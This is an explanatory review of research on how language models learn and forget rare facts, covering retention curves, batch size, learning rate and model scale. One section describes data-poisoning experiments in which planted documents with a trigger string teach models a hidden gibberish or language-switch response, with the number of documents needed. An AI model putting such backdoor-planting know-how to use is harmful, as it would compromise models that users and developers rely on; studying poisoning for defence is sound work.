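Because Adam keeps a running average of gradients, the effect of a batch builds up over several steps. Chang and colleagues therefore looked for the highest score within 50 steps of each exposure. They defined the immediate gain (which they call effectivity) as

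immediate gain = (log probability at the peak) − (log probability just before the exposure)

To measure retention, they took the peak after the last exposure as the starting point and calculated, for each later step t,

retention(t) = (log probability t steps after the peak − log probability before the first exposure) / (log probability at the peak − log probability before the first exposure)

Retention is 1 at the peak and 0 when the model predicts the phrase no better than it did before training on the passage. For a passage with ten exposures, retention is the share of the combined gain that remains, and it doesn't separate the contribution of each exposure.

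### A jump, then a slow decline

The scores rose sharply after every exposure and then fell back. They rose most on copied sentences, less on reworded ones, and least on sentences that required combining statements. When each exposure used a new paraphrase, the gap between copied and reworded sentences almost closed. Repeating passages word for word produced larger gains on all three kinds of probe, but the model lost those gains faster. A thousand steps after the last insertion, scores were similar for the repeated and paraphrased passages.

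One exposure among 2,048 sequences therefore has a measurable effect, and some of it lasts until the next exposure. Chang and colleagues describe factual learning as an accumulation of these small, partly forgotten gains. The first exposure to a passage produced the largest gain, and later exposures produced smaller, fairly constant gains.

The seven-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the one-billion-parameter model when both started from their middle checkpoints with the same learning rate. But the model that had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than the one that had trained on 170 billion. The learning rate was lower at the later checkpoints, which could have hidden an improvement, so Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment from all three checkpoints at one constant learning rate. The gains still didn't grow with more pretraining. Chang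 and colleagues suggest that a longer training run helps mainly because it exposes the model to more facts, more often, rather than because the model becomes quicker at learning each one.

Retention fell in a nearly straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of the number of steps since the peak:

retention(t₂) ≈ retention(t₁) − a · log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

The decay constant a is the share of the peak gain lost each time the elapsed time grows tenfold. With a = 0.25, the model loses a quarter of the peak gain between steps 10 and 100, and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000. The fitted line accounted for more than 80% of the variation in average retention on copied and reworded sentences, and more than 65% on the others.

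Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but the formula describes logarithmic decay. The difference affects one of their main conclusions, the projected point of total loss. They can project such a point because a logarithmic curve reaches zero at a definite time, whereas a decaying power law approaches zero without reaching it.

### The same experiment with 128 sequences per batch

To test the effect of batch size, Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 (about 262,000 tokens) and trained the larger model again from each checkpoint. The smaller batch generally gave larger immediate gains, but retention usually fell faster. The table shows their results for sentences copied from passages that were repeated word for word. They reported the point of complete forgetting in tokens, and dividing by the number of tokens per batch converts it to training steps.

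| Checkpoint (tokens already read) | Sequences per batch | Decay constant | Projected total loss (billion tokens) | Projected total loss (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 billion | 2,048 | 0.26 | 102 | 24,000 |
| 170 billion | 128 | 0.26 | 8.7 | 33,000 |
| 500 billion | 2,048 | 0.25 | 105 | 25,000 |
| 500 billion | 128 | 0.31 | 2.8 | 11,000 |
| 1.5 trillion | 2,048 | 0.20 | 389 | 93,000 |
| 1.5 trillion | 128 | 0.30 | 4.2 | 16,000 |

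At the middle checkpoint, the model was projected to lose the fact completely after about 10^11.02 tokens with the large batch and 10^9.45 with the small batch, a 37-fold difference. Most of this difference comes from counting in tokens rather than training steps. A small-batch run takes 16 steps to process the text that a large-batch run processes in one, so if both lost the fact at the same rate per step, they would still differ 16-fold in tokens. Measured in steps, the fact lasted only about 2.3 times as long with the large batch.

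The gap is smaller still over the period that Chang and colleagues observed. Their fitted lines give retention of about 31% with the large batch and 27% with the small one at 1,500 steps after the peak. The gap is much wider when the models are compared after equal amounts of text. The small-batch model reads about 390 million tokens in 1,500 steps. The large-batch model reads the same amount in 94 steps, when its fitted retention is still about 61%.

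Retention is also measured as a share of each model's gain, and those gains differed. If the small-batch model's total gain at the peak was at least 15% larger than the large-batch model's, it still had a larger gain left after 1,500 steps. To be ahead after equal amounts of text, its peak gain would have to be about 2.3 times as large.

Chang and colleagues report 18 comparisons of large and small batches, covering three kinds of probe, two ways of repeating passages and three checkpoints. The decay constant was higher with the small batch in 16 comparisons and the same in the other two, both at the earliest checkpoint. In those two, total loss was projected to take more steps with the small batch. The widest gap, also at the earliest checkpoint, was for paraphrased passages and probes that required combining statements. The decay constant was 0.14 with the large batch and 0.27 with the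 small one, and the projected numbers of steps to total loss differed 41-fold. But the large-batch projection, about 270,000 steps, is based on only 1,500 steps of observation.

### What else changed with the batch

Chang and colleagues conclude that large batches help a model retain facts, but their comparison does not isolate the effect of batch size because they kept the learning rate the same (0.000237 for the middle checkpoint). By the first-order argument, a batch one sixteenth the size would need a learning rate about a quarter as high under Adam for each exposure to teach the same amount. Leaving the rate unchanged makes each exposure teach more, which fits the larger gains in the small-batch run. It also lets each noisy small batch move the weights further, so other text can undo the gains sooner. A fairer test would try several learning rates at each batch size and compare the best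 results.

The small-batch runs also began with Adam's running averages reset to zero, which made the first steps unstable. Chang and colleagues attribute the low gains on passages that appeared only once to this instability, since those passages appeared at the start. The reset probably doesn't explain the faster forgetting. The runs with one constant learning rate also used 128 sequences per batch but kept the running averages, and their decay constant at the middle checkpoint was 0.30, almost the same as the 0.31 after a reset.

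The invented passages also made up a far larger share of the small batches. Chang and colleagues don't state how many invented passages they put in each batch, either in the paper or in the guide to their code, KAIST AI's *factual-knowledge-acquisition*. But they assigned a different set of 40 passages to each of the three timetables, all starting at the same step. If one run used all three sets, as this division suggests, the first modified batch contained 120 passages and the next nine contained 80 each.

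The inserted passages appeared in 6% and then 4% of the 2,048 sequences in a large batch, but in 94% and then 63% of the 128 in a small one. Each passage filled only part of its sequence, but most sequences in the modified small batches would still have opened with GPT-4's encyclopedic prose about invented subjects. GPT-4 had instructions to start and end every sentence with a named entity, and most of the phrases missing from the probes are names or descriptions from the ends of such sentences. A model could improve on many probes at once by learning this style, without learning which name belongs where. Training on ordinary text would then make it forget the style as well as the facts. Some of the larger gain and faster loss with small batches may therefore come from the unusual mix of text in 10 batches, which a rare fact in GPT-3's training would not have produced.

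Chang and colleagues list among their work's limitations that they did not test more batch sizes and learning rates. In their conference slides, they state the conclusion more cautiously than in the paper, writing that a reduced batch "may lead to faster forgetting".

### Later tests of batch size

In a more systematic test, *Octen-WebGR* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned language models to name the web page that a search query leads to. For the query "nyt connections", for example, the model must produce the two-token code of a particular puzzle page. The codes have no meaning outside the search system, so each pair of query and page resembles a fact that the model must store in its weights.

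Xu and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion weights on pairs leading to 32 million pages, showing it each pair twice. They repeated the run with batches from half to four times the original size, and also tested a doubled batch on a model with four billion weights. They kept the samples in the same order every time. In the main comparison, they scaled the learning rate in proportion to the batch size.

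Xu and colleagues measured the time since an exposure by adding up the learning rates of all the steps that followed it. On this scale, forgetting was nearly the same at every batch size. When the sum was about six times as large, pairs kept 67% to 72% as much of their gain across batch sizes in the smaller model, and 65% to 66% as much in the larger one. They attribute this to Adam, whose step size is roughly proportional to the learning rate at any batch size, so the sum of learning rates tracks how far the weights have moved.

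The model also learned more per exposure with larger batches, provided the learning rate rose too. Doubling the batch size B and the learning rate η raised the share of trained queries for which the four-billion-weight model ranked the right page first from 37.9% to 43.5%. This agrees with the calculation for Adam, in which the effect of one exposure scales as η/√B, so doubling both should multiply the effect by about 1.4. When Xu and colleagues enlarged the batch without changing the learning rate, the result was worse than with the original batch.

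Xu and colleagues argue that cumulative learning rate also explains why Chang's group saw slower forgetting as the learning rate fell. The figures in the table partly support this. Multiplying each projected number of steps by the checkpoint's starting learning rate gives values between 5.9 and 9.4 for the three large-batch runs, a much narrower spread than that of the step counts. For the small-batch runs, however, the values range from 1.6 to 9.3. Either batch size has a further effect on forgetting, or the other differences between Chang's runs and the long projections distort the comparison.

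The search experiment also differs from pretraining in that it trained only on examples of one task, with answers two tokens long. Interference from millions of similar pairs may not behave like interference from ordinary web pages. The experiment also had only one run per setting.

*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compares batch sizes in pretraining, using models with one billion weights and a fixed amount of computation. Larger batches made the models reproduce more of their training text word for word, and the increase was greatest for sequences that appeared more than 32 times in training. In the OLMo runs of Merrill and colleagues, however, the smallest batch led to the best predictions of correct answers. The two results come from different models and data, so they don't show that changing the batch size in a single model would have opposite effects on reciting text and answering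 questions.

Two other tests are less closely related to rare facts. In fine-tuning experiments, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that at low learning rates, a batch size of 16 generally matched or beat larger batches on the new task without making the model forget more of its earlier abilities. The model read the data a fixed number of times, so a smaller batch meant more steps. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) reports that larger batches reduced forgetting in a network with a single hidden layer, but the benefit levelled off once a batch held about a quarter of the dataset, or 10 of its 40 points. A language model's training text is far too large for any practical batch to contain a quarter of it.

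None of these experiments repeats Chang and colleagues' test using isolated facts, ordinary pretraining text and several learning rates for each batch size. The evidence so far suggests that a model forgets mostly in proportion to how far later steps move its weights. If so, a large batch can help because fewer steps separate two exposures to a fact, provided the learning rate is high enough for each exposure to produce a useful gain.

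### The longest learnable interval

Chang and colleagues projected when the gain from seeing a fact would be completely lost, and from this proposed an explanation of why models fail to learn rare facts. If a fact's exposures are so far apart that each gain disappears before the next exposure, the model can never accumulate enough probability to state the fact, however long training lasts. They call the longest interval that still allows learning the learnability threshold. A popular fact reappears well within this threshold, so its gains add up. The researchers also suggest that larger and more varied collections of text help by bringing more facts within the threshold.

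The following calculation, which is original, shows what the fitted curve implies if the gains simply add up. Suppose each exposure produces the same immediate gain, and each gain fades along the line for the large batch at the middle checkpoint, reaching zero after 25,000 steps. With exposures every Δ steps, the total just before the next exposure settles at

total = (immediate gain) × 0.25 × Σ log₁₀(25,000 / (kΔ))

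where k counts back through the earlier exposures that have not yet faded completely. If exposures come every 100 steps, the total settles at about 27 times the gain from one exposure. At intervals of 940 steps, it settles at about 2.6 times that gain, and at intervals of 10,000 steps at only 12% of it. A fact could thus fall well within the threshold and still remain unlearned. The total also stops growing after 25,000 steps, because each new gain then only replaces an older one that has run out. Under these assumptions, what matters is how often the fact comes up within a certain stretch of training, and there is no sharp line between learnable and unlearnable facts.

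The result of applying the threshold to GPT-3 depends on whether time is measured in steps or in some other way. Measured in steps, a fact found in only one Wikipedia article came up about every 28,000 steps, just beyond the 25,000 projected for OLMo. A fact found in 100 documents came up every 940 steps, well within that limit.

GPT-3 trained on about three billion tokens between exposures to the 100-document fact. That is slightly more than the 2.8 billion at which the small-batch OLMo run would have lost everything, and far less than the 105 billion projected for the large-batch run. Comparing cumulative learning rates gives a different result again. For OLMo, 25,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.000237 add up to 5.9. At GPT-3's peak learning rate of 0.00006, reaching the same sum would take about 99,000 steps, which is longer than its entire training, so even the Wikipedia fact would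 fall within the threshold. This conversion is also unreliable, because GPT-3 has 25 times as many weights as the larger OLMo model, and learning rates aren't directly comparable between models of such different sizes.

GPT-3's learning rate also fell during training, so its late exposures should have faded more slowly. Results from the search system partly support this. Xu and colleagues compared training pairs from the final stretch, when the learning rate was falling, with earlier pairs. One of their models ranked the right page first for 45.3% of the late pairs and 30.0% of the earlier ones. The difference shrank to 1.8 points when they sampled pairs according to how often users clicked on them, and it disappeared in a later round of training in which the learning rate fell more gradually over a longer period. A single interval can't describe a whole training run if the timing of an exposure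 matters in this way.

The projection is an average over many probes after ten exposures in quick succession, so it doesn't show how long the gain from one isolated sentence would last. Chang and colleagues note that the real threshold probably differs between types of fact, depending, for instance, on how many related facts appear in the training text or contradict the new one. They measured probabilities and didn't have the models generate text, so they didn't establish how much the probability must rise before a model states the fact.

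### From higher probabilities to correct answers

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) addressed that last point with a feedback system. They trained a version of OLMo 2 with about 1.5 billion weights from scratch on 210 billion tokens, in 100,000 steps, and inserted descriptions of invented entities following Chang and colleagues' approach. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the model's probability for the invented facts, then inserted them more often if it was too low or less often if it was too high.

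The probability stayed close to the planned course and finished at 0.05, against a target of 0.08. At the end, the model correctly answered 25% of factual questions about the entities without worked examples, so it had some usable knowledge even with a fairly low probability on the probes. The inserted text came to 26 million tokens, about 0.012% of the total. That is a tiny share for a whole group of facts, but the program could insert them more often whenever the model began to forget. A rare fact in ordinary text doesn't get this adjustment.

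*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset designed to separate learning facts from memorising word sequences. It contains documents about fictional events, written to resemble ordinary web text, with questions and answers. The questions are a stricter test than Chang's copied sentences.

How long a model remembers an inserted fact also depends on how the fact relates to what the model already knows. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* describes experiments with Outlandish, a set of invented texts that range from the commonplace to the random. The longest-remembered facts fell between these extremes. They conflicted with common knowledge, and models remembered them for tens of thousands of training steps. An invented fact about a government of Mars may therefore fade at a different rate from an unsurprising one,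 such as the opening date of a lighthouse. If so, decay constants measured on exotic passages may not hold for the ordinary facts that make up most of an encyclopedia.

### Invented categories at the original batch size

Learning a fact about one thing can also change what a model predicts about similar things. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) studied this using eight imaginary entities arranged in a family tree, with made-up words for all names and properties. Closely related entities shared more properties, but the training text never mentioned the categories. For example, a model might be trained on the fact that a "bisder" has a certain property, then tested on whether it predicted the same property for a "ruper", the bisder's closest relative.

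They continued training models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, and two OLMo 2 models. Each batch held 32 sequences, four of which contained statements about the imaginary entities. They inserted these statements for 5,000 steps, then trained on ordinary text for another 5,000. The statements followed 30 sentence patterns, and 10 of the 12 patterns used for testing were not among them.

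The models gave the highest probability to properties stated directly in their training text, a lower probability to the property of the entity's closest relative, and a still lower one to properties of more distant entities. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties that defined the categories, the difference between close and distant relatives disappeared. How far the models extended a new fact to other entities therefore depended on the pattern of shared properties.

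These researchers used small batches for most of their experiments because they lacked the resources for full-sized ones. To check whether this mattered, they trained the Pythia model with 160 million weights again at its original batch size of 1,024 sequences, or about two million tokens. They kept the number of inserted sequences per batch the same, so each batch contained the same invented facts among far more ordinary text. The share of tokens carrying those facts fell from 2–4% to 0.06–0.13%.

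The model still learned the facts and favoured close relatives over distant ones. But it gave all the invented properties lower probabilities, and it took longer to distinguish close relatives from distant ones. The first-order argument predicts this when a batch grows and the learning rate stays the same. The test measures the effect of dilution at a fixed number of exposures and steps. It doesn't compare large batches with small ones over the same text, because the full-batch run also processed 32 times as much text.

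The inserted facts appeared in every batch for 5,000 steps. In preliminary trials with less frequent insertions, the models failed to memorise even the statements they were trained on. When the insertions stopped in the main experiment, interference from ordinary text made both the direct facts and the preference for close relatives fade within a few hundred steps.

Sobotka and colleagues also found that, at the same learning rate, later checkpoints spread new properties along the family tree more accurately. Chang's group had seen no increase in the immediate gain at later checkpoints, even on the probes meant to require combining statements. The two results are compatible because a model can get better at extending a new fact to the right things without a larger gain in the probability of the stated fact itself.

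Larger models showed the opposite pattern. Given the same amount of inserted text, they memorised the stated facts faster but had a weaker preference for close relatives. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that larger models group the entities into categories less because they can store each statement separately. The larger gains that Chang and colleagues measured in the seven-billion-weight model may therefore come with less of this kind of generalisation, at least while the model has been trained on only a limited number of examples.

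## How the number and spacing of examples and the size of the model affect retention

A model's ability to state a rare fact at the end of training might depend on how many times the fact appeared, its share of the text, or how far apart its appearances were. If n exposures are spread evenly over D tokens, one appears every D/n tokens, so adding unrelated text shrinks the fact's share and widens the gaps by the same factor. The learnability threshold that Chang and colleagues proposed implies that enough dilution would stop a model from ever learning the fact. One large experiment found that dilution made almost no difference, but others found that it mattered. Much of this disagreement is due to differences in the size of the model relative to the amount of text.

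### A response learned from 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how many documents someone would have to plant in a model's training text to change its behaviour. The experiments also measure how many examples a model needs to learn something rare. Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by an unusual string (the trigger) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that had learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text elsewhere.

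They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smallest models, with 600 million and 2 billion weights, on half and double that amount of text. The training text ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They ran each setting three times, which produced 72 models in all.

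The researchers measured the response by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 planted documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, no model learned the response. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training tokens, or one document per billion tokens, and 0.0035% of the smallest model's when it was trained on its usual amount of text, or one document every 48 million tokens. The response also emerged at similar points in training, after the models had seen similar numbers of planted documents.

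Most of these comparisons change model size along with the amount of text, so a larger model's ability to learn from fewer examples could be hiding the effect of dilution. Souly and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The runs with half and double the text isolate dilution and show little effect, but they cover only a fourfold range in the amount of text.

A planted document also supplies far more training signal than a sentence about a lighthouse. Each planted document contains about 650 random tokens, so 250 of them supply some 160,000 tokens that all train the same response. A hundred sentences giving the Port Arden lighthouse's date supply about 200 tokens that spell the year. A threshold somewhere between 100 and 250 planted documents is therefore weak evidence of how many mentions an ordinary fact needs.

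### Separate steps and examples that share a batch

To test whether it matters if the examples arrive in separate batches, Souly and colleagues resumed training a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights from its halfway point. This time, they trained the model to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin words. They used batches of 1,024 sequences and varied the share of planted sequences in each affected batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch occurred (every step, every second step or every fifth step).

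When planted examples made up a fixed share of each batch that contained them, the model needed about the same number of examples regardless of how many ordinary batches came in between. It needed more examples when that share was larger. The researchers hypothesize that the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on the planted text.

There are two mathematical reasons to expect such an effect. Planted examples in the same batch produce much the same correction to the weights. Adam also rescales each weight's update, so once these examples dominate the gradient for a weight, adding more of them barely increases the update.

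The number of steps isn't the whole explanation either. In another test, the researchers trained the same model on batches made up entirely of planted examples, and it learned the response after about four steps, which contained about 4,000 examples in total. They got this result from checkpoints early, midway and late in training, using the same learning rate each time, so earlier training on ordinary text had not made the response harder to learn.

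The distinction hardly matters for a rare fact, because its exposures almost always fall in different batches. Souly and colleagues note that the effect appeared only with many examples per batch, and even at the lowest share in the Pythia test, each affected batch contained about 100 planted examples.

The fine-tuning experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo used one example per batch, so each planted example had its own training step. The model needed 50 to 90 planted examples to switch language at least 80% of the time, whether the whole dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But this number depended strongly on the learning rate, so it is nearly constant only for a given rate. With 1,000 examples in total, reducing the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of planted examples needed from 20 to 90.

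In a different fine-tuning experiment, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that one pass over a large dataset and ten passes over a small one gave similar results when the number of steps was the same.

### When more text weakens the same examples

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) reports that diluting repeated examples with more training text greatly reduced their effect. The researchers inserted questions from seven standard tests into the training text of models built to GPT-3's design, then compared accuracy on those questions with accuracy on questions they had left out. In a model with 124 million weights, including a question 12 times raised accuracy by 18 percentage points after about 5 billion tokens of training, but made no measurable difference after about 37 billion.

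Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. When all models trained on 7 billion tokens, four copies raised accuracy by 5 points in the smallest model and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion weights. Bordt and colleagues then increased model size and training text together, keeping the ratio at 20 tokens per weight. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Weights | Training text (billion tokens) | Questions left out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
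|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 7 | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 15.5 | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 32 | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

The largest model gained more than twice as much from 4 or 12 copies as the smallest did, even though it trained on 13 times as much text. This agrees with the planted-document results, where larger models also trained on more text.

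To measure forgetting directly, researchers inserted questions during one early part of training, then continued with ordinary text. Even for questions inserted 144 times, the advantage in accuracy disappeared within about 12 billion tokens. When the researchers instead continued training on the same 100 million tokens repeatedly, forgetting levelled off before it was complete. Much of the forgetting therefore comes from training on new text.

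The same team repeated the test on OLMo models with one and seven billion weights, inserting each question four times. The larger model's accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but it lost 87% of that gain over 25,000 further training steps. The smaller model forgot faster. Its forgetting curve matched the larger model's when stretched by a factor of 5.9, the ratio of their numbers of weights. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that the amount of text a model can train on before it forgets grows in proportion to its size.

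Weight decay also contributes to forgetting. An update keeps a share of its original size equal to the product of (1 − ηλ) over all later steps, where η is the learning rate at each step and λ is the decay setting. Bordt and colleagues calculated that this shrinks updates from the first 40% of OLMo-7B's training to almost nothing by the end. With GPT-3's published settings, the same calculation shows even the earliest updates keeping roughly 70% of their size. In experiments with four decay settings, models forgot faster than this product alone would predict, and they also forgot with no decay at all, so interference from other text must account for the rest.

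In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested material closer to ordinary facts. They inserted book passages, test questions and invented biographies from 1 to 256 times into the training text of models with one and eight billion weights. The biographies gave details such as birthplace, university and date of birth. On nearly every measure, models memorised less from the same texts, repeated the same number of times, when trained on 500 billion tokens rather than 100 billion. The larger model needed fewer copies to memorise a text than the smaller one. In the shorter runs, even a single copy of a trivia question could measurably raise accuracy on it.

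Both teams also examined when the copies appeared. When Wei and colleagues confined the copies to the first quarter of a run, the finished model had not retained them. Confining them to the last quarter made the model retain more than spreading them over the whole run. Bordt and colleagues, however, found the largest gains for questions whose copies fell evenly across training, with smaller gains when the copies came mostly near the end. Wei's group packed every copy into one quarter of the run, whereas Bordt's placed copies at random and then grouped the questions by where their copies had landed. It remains unclear how much even spacing helps once recency is taken into account.

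### A ranking of what a network learns

Why would a larger model hold on to rare lessons for longer? Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that in a small model, common lessons keep overwriting rare ones. They start from a standard formula for the loss of a model with N weights trained on D tokens:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

More text shrinks only the last term. A/N^α remains however long a small model trains, which sets a limit that a large enough model can get below with a finite amount of text. If the formula holds, the small model never learns some of what the large one does. Huang and colleagues treat this as motivation rather than proof, because such formulas may fail at extremes.

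To find out what gets left behind, they built an artificial mixture of regression tasks, in which a network predicts numbers from other numbers. The input is a list of random numbers, and in each task the network must predict the values of that list along certain directions, which they call features. Feature j of task k has a strength λ(k,j), which sets how much it contributes to the answer, and task k makes up a share π(k) of the examples. Different tasks use perpendicular directions, so learning one doesn't help with another.

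The network first compresses the input to N numbers, where N is its width, and all tasks share this compressed version. A separate decoder for each task then produces the answer. With the best possible decoders, the average loss is the sum of π(k) · λ(k,j) over every feature that the compression has lost. The best network of width N therefore keeps the N features with the highest

utility = π(k) · λ(k,j)

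or frequency times strength. In runs with 32 tasks, the losses closely followed this ranking. A narrow network failed on the rare tasks even though it could have represented any of them separately. Training ten times longer made no difference. When the researchers also varied how tasks divided their strength among features, some features of rare tasks ranked above weaker features of common tasks, and the networks learned them in the predicted order.

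Here is an invented example with two common tasks, A and B, and one rare task.

| Feature | Frequency | Strength | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, feature 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| B, feature 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.29 |
| A, feature 2 | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| B, feature 2 | 0.29 | 0.2 | 0.058 |
| Rare task | 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 |
| A, feature 3 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| B, feature 3 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.0029 |

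The rare task fits in a network of width 5 but not in one of width 4. Making the task more frequent can have the same effect as widening the network. If it made up 10% of the examples and the shares of the other two tasks shrank in proportion, its utility would be 0.10, above that of B's second feature, now at 0.053, and a width of 4 would be enough.

### The pull of common tasks and the width a rare feature needs

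The ranking describes the best possible network. Huang and colleagues also analysed what happens during training. Let μ₁ be the highest utility of any common feature, and let δ be the total utility of the common features that the network has not yet captured. The length of the gradient from all common tasks together (their pull on the shared layer) satisfies

pull ≤ 2 · √(μ₁ · δ)

Common tasks can move the network strongly only while it still has much to learn about them. In the example, when the network has captured only the first features of A and B, δ is 0.208 and the pull is at most 0.76. Once it has also captured their second features, δ is 0.0099 and the limit falls to 0.17. A wide network can capture all these features and still have room for rare tasks.

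The inequality sets only an upper limit. A narrow network that has settled on the best solution for its common tasks feels no pull from them at all, despite everything it has failed to capture. What prevents it from learning a rare feature is that the common tasks push back as soon as it starts to move away. Suppose the network turns one of its N directions by an angle θ, from a common feature with utility μ towards a rare feature with utility u. The average loss changes by

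(μ − u) · sin²θ

With width 4, the weakest common feature in the example has utility 0.058, so turning its direction 30 degrees towards the rare feature raises the loss by 0.012, and further training turns it back. With width 5, the weakest common feature has utility 0.007, and the same turn lowers the loss by 0.00075, so the rare feature takes over. The critical width, 5 in this example, is the smallest N at which the N-th highest utility among the common features is no greater than the rare feature's utility.

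A network with a single direction illustrates how a model forgets a rare task between exposures. Let θ be the angle of that direction from the common task towards the rare one. When θ is small, each common update multiplies it by about 1 − 2η, so G common updates multiply it by about e^(−2ηG). The share of the rare task that the network captures is sin²θ, which is therefore multiplied by about e^(−4ηG). With η = 0.001, this share falls to 67% of its initial value after 100 common updates and to 0.6% after 1,280.

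This decay is exponential, whereas Chang and colleagues found that retention fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Souly and colleagues saw a similarly slow decline in one of their planted responses. A real model spreads what it learns over many directions, and if some of them decay much more slowly than others, total retention could fall this gradually, though nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

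Huang and colleagues tested retention by withholding the rare task for 64 to 1,280 steps, then presenting many examples of it in one batch, enough to keep its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned some of the rare task from each of these batches but forgot nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to improve with each one.

### Rare tasks in real language models

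To see whether the same thing happens in language models, Huang and colleagues trained OLMo models with roughly 4 million to 4 billion weights on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. Most runs used batches of 4.2 million tokens, a little larger than GPT-3's. The researchers inserted two artificial tasks that used 100 random tokens, each standing for a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, a label after two tokens showed whether the first number was smaller. In the addition task, a third token stood for the sum of the first two numbers, minus 100 if the sum was 100 or more. The researchers left half of the 10,000 possible pairs out of training to check whether a model had learned the rule or only the examples.

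The tasks appeared anywhere from about 1,000 times per batch to once every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the less frequent versions. On addition, only larger models trained on the task often enough learned to solve unseen pairs. This ability appeared suddenly, well after they had memorised the training pairs.

Models of different sizes that predicted ordinary text equally well were also about equally good at the comparison task when it appeared ten or more times per batch, though larger models reached that point sooner. When the task appeared once per batch, the smaller models stopped improving one after another while the larger ones continued, so size affected whether a model could learn the task at all.

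The researchers also widened the gaps between insertions while keeping the overall frequency fixed, from one example in every batch to 10 examples every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 examples every 100 batches. These runs used shorter sequences, which cut the batch to about half a million tokens. Short gaps made almost no difference, but longer ones made the models worse at the task.

Widening the gaps in this way also packs more examples into each batch. At the longest gap, about a tenth of the sequences in an affected batch contained the task. Souly and colleagues found that a model learns less from each example when many share a batch, so part of the damage could come from the task appearing in fewer separate training steps. The problem is worse in the artificial regression test, where the rare task filled roughly three quarters of the batch at the longest gap. Measurements taken between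 exposures are better evidence of forgetting, and in these, smaller models lost more of what they gained from each batch.

Huang and colleagues examined the gradients to find the cause of this loss. They chose neurons in the first MLP layer that mattered most for the comparison task and calculated the direction in which the task as a whole would change their weights. They measured how closely other gradients lined up with that direction by the cosine of the angle between them (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

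At the steps that contained the task, the gradient of the whole batch had a cosine of 0.08 ± 0.02 with the task direction in the one-billion-weight model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300-million-weight model. In the 20-million-weight model, this cosine varied widely from batch to batch whether or not the task was present, because the gradient from ordinary text alone had a cosine of 0.10 ± 0.09 with the task direction. In the one-billion-weight model, the cosine for ordinary text was almost exactly zero, ± 0.02.

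These cosines correspond to the cross terms in the first-order formula, where a positive value means that other text helps, so the average of 0.10 alone doesn't show damage. The large swings make learning unreliable because they move the same weights by amounts unrelated to the examples the model has seen. Some of the improvement with size comes from geometry, because random directions are closer to perpendicular in a larger space. Their typical cosine falls as one over the square root of the number of dimensions. The largest of these three models is about 11 times as wide as the smallest, which alone would shrink chance overlaps by a factor of about 3.3 if the researchers compared equal numbers of neurons, while the measured swings shrank by a factor of 4.5.

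*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that larger models retain more of what they have learned. The researchers trained small models of different sizes to predict English text equally well, then fine-tuned them on Spanish to the same loss. The larger models lost less of their English. A model with six million weights, trained on 17,000 tokens per weight, couldn't improve its Spanish without getting worse at English. The researchers attribute this to a lack of spare capacity, since a model can store only a limited amount.

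Replay, which mixes old text back into the fine-tuning data, reduced forgetting much more than model size did. A fact that recurs during pretraining is naturally replayed, which may be why the timing of exposures matters so much in Wei's and Bordt's experiments.

### Reconciling a fixed count with forgetting over long gaps

A simple calculation, original to this account, shows how a near-constant count and forgetting over long gaps can both occur. Suppose that a model with N weights retains an exposure for cN tokens of further training, as the two OLMo models in Bordt's experiment suggest, and that it trains on r tokens per weight, or rN in total. If n exposures fall evenly across the run, the number still in effect at the end is

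n · (cN / rN) = n · c/r

Model size cancels out of the formula. When the training text and the number of weights grow in proportion, r stays the same, so a fixed number of exposures has the same effect at every scale. When the text grows and the model doesn't, r rises and the model retains fewer exposures. The formula crudely assumes a sharp cutoff after cN tokens, but it fits the general pattern of the results.

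| Experiment | Model size (weights) | Tokens per weight | Effect of more text with the same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million and 2 billion | 10 to 40 | little |
| Wei and colleagues | 8 billion | 12 to 62 | weaker memorisation |
| Bordt and colleagues | 124 million | 40 to 300 | gain from 12 copies disappears |

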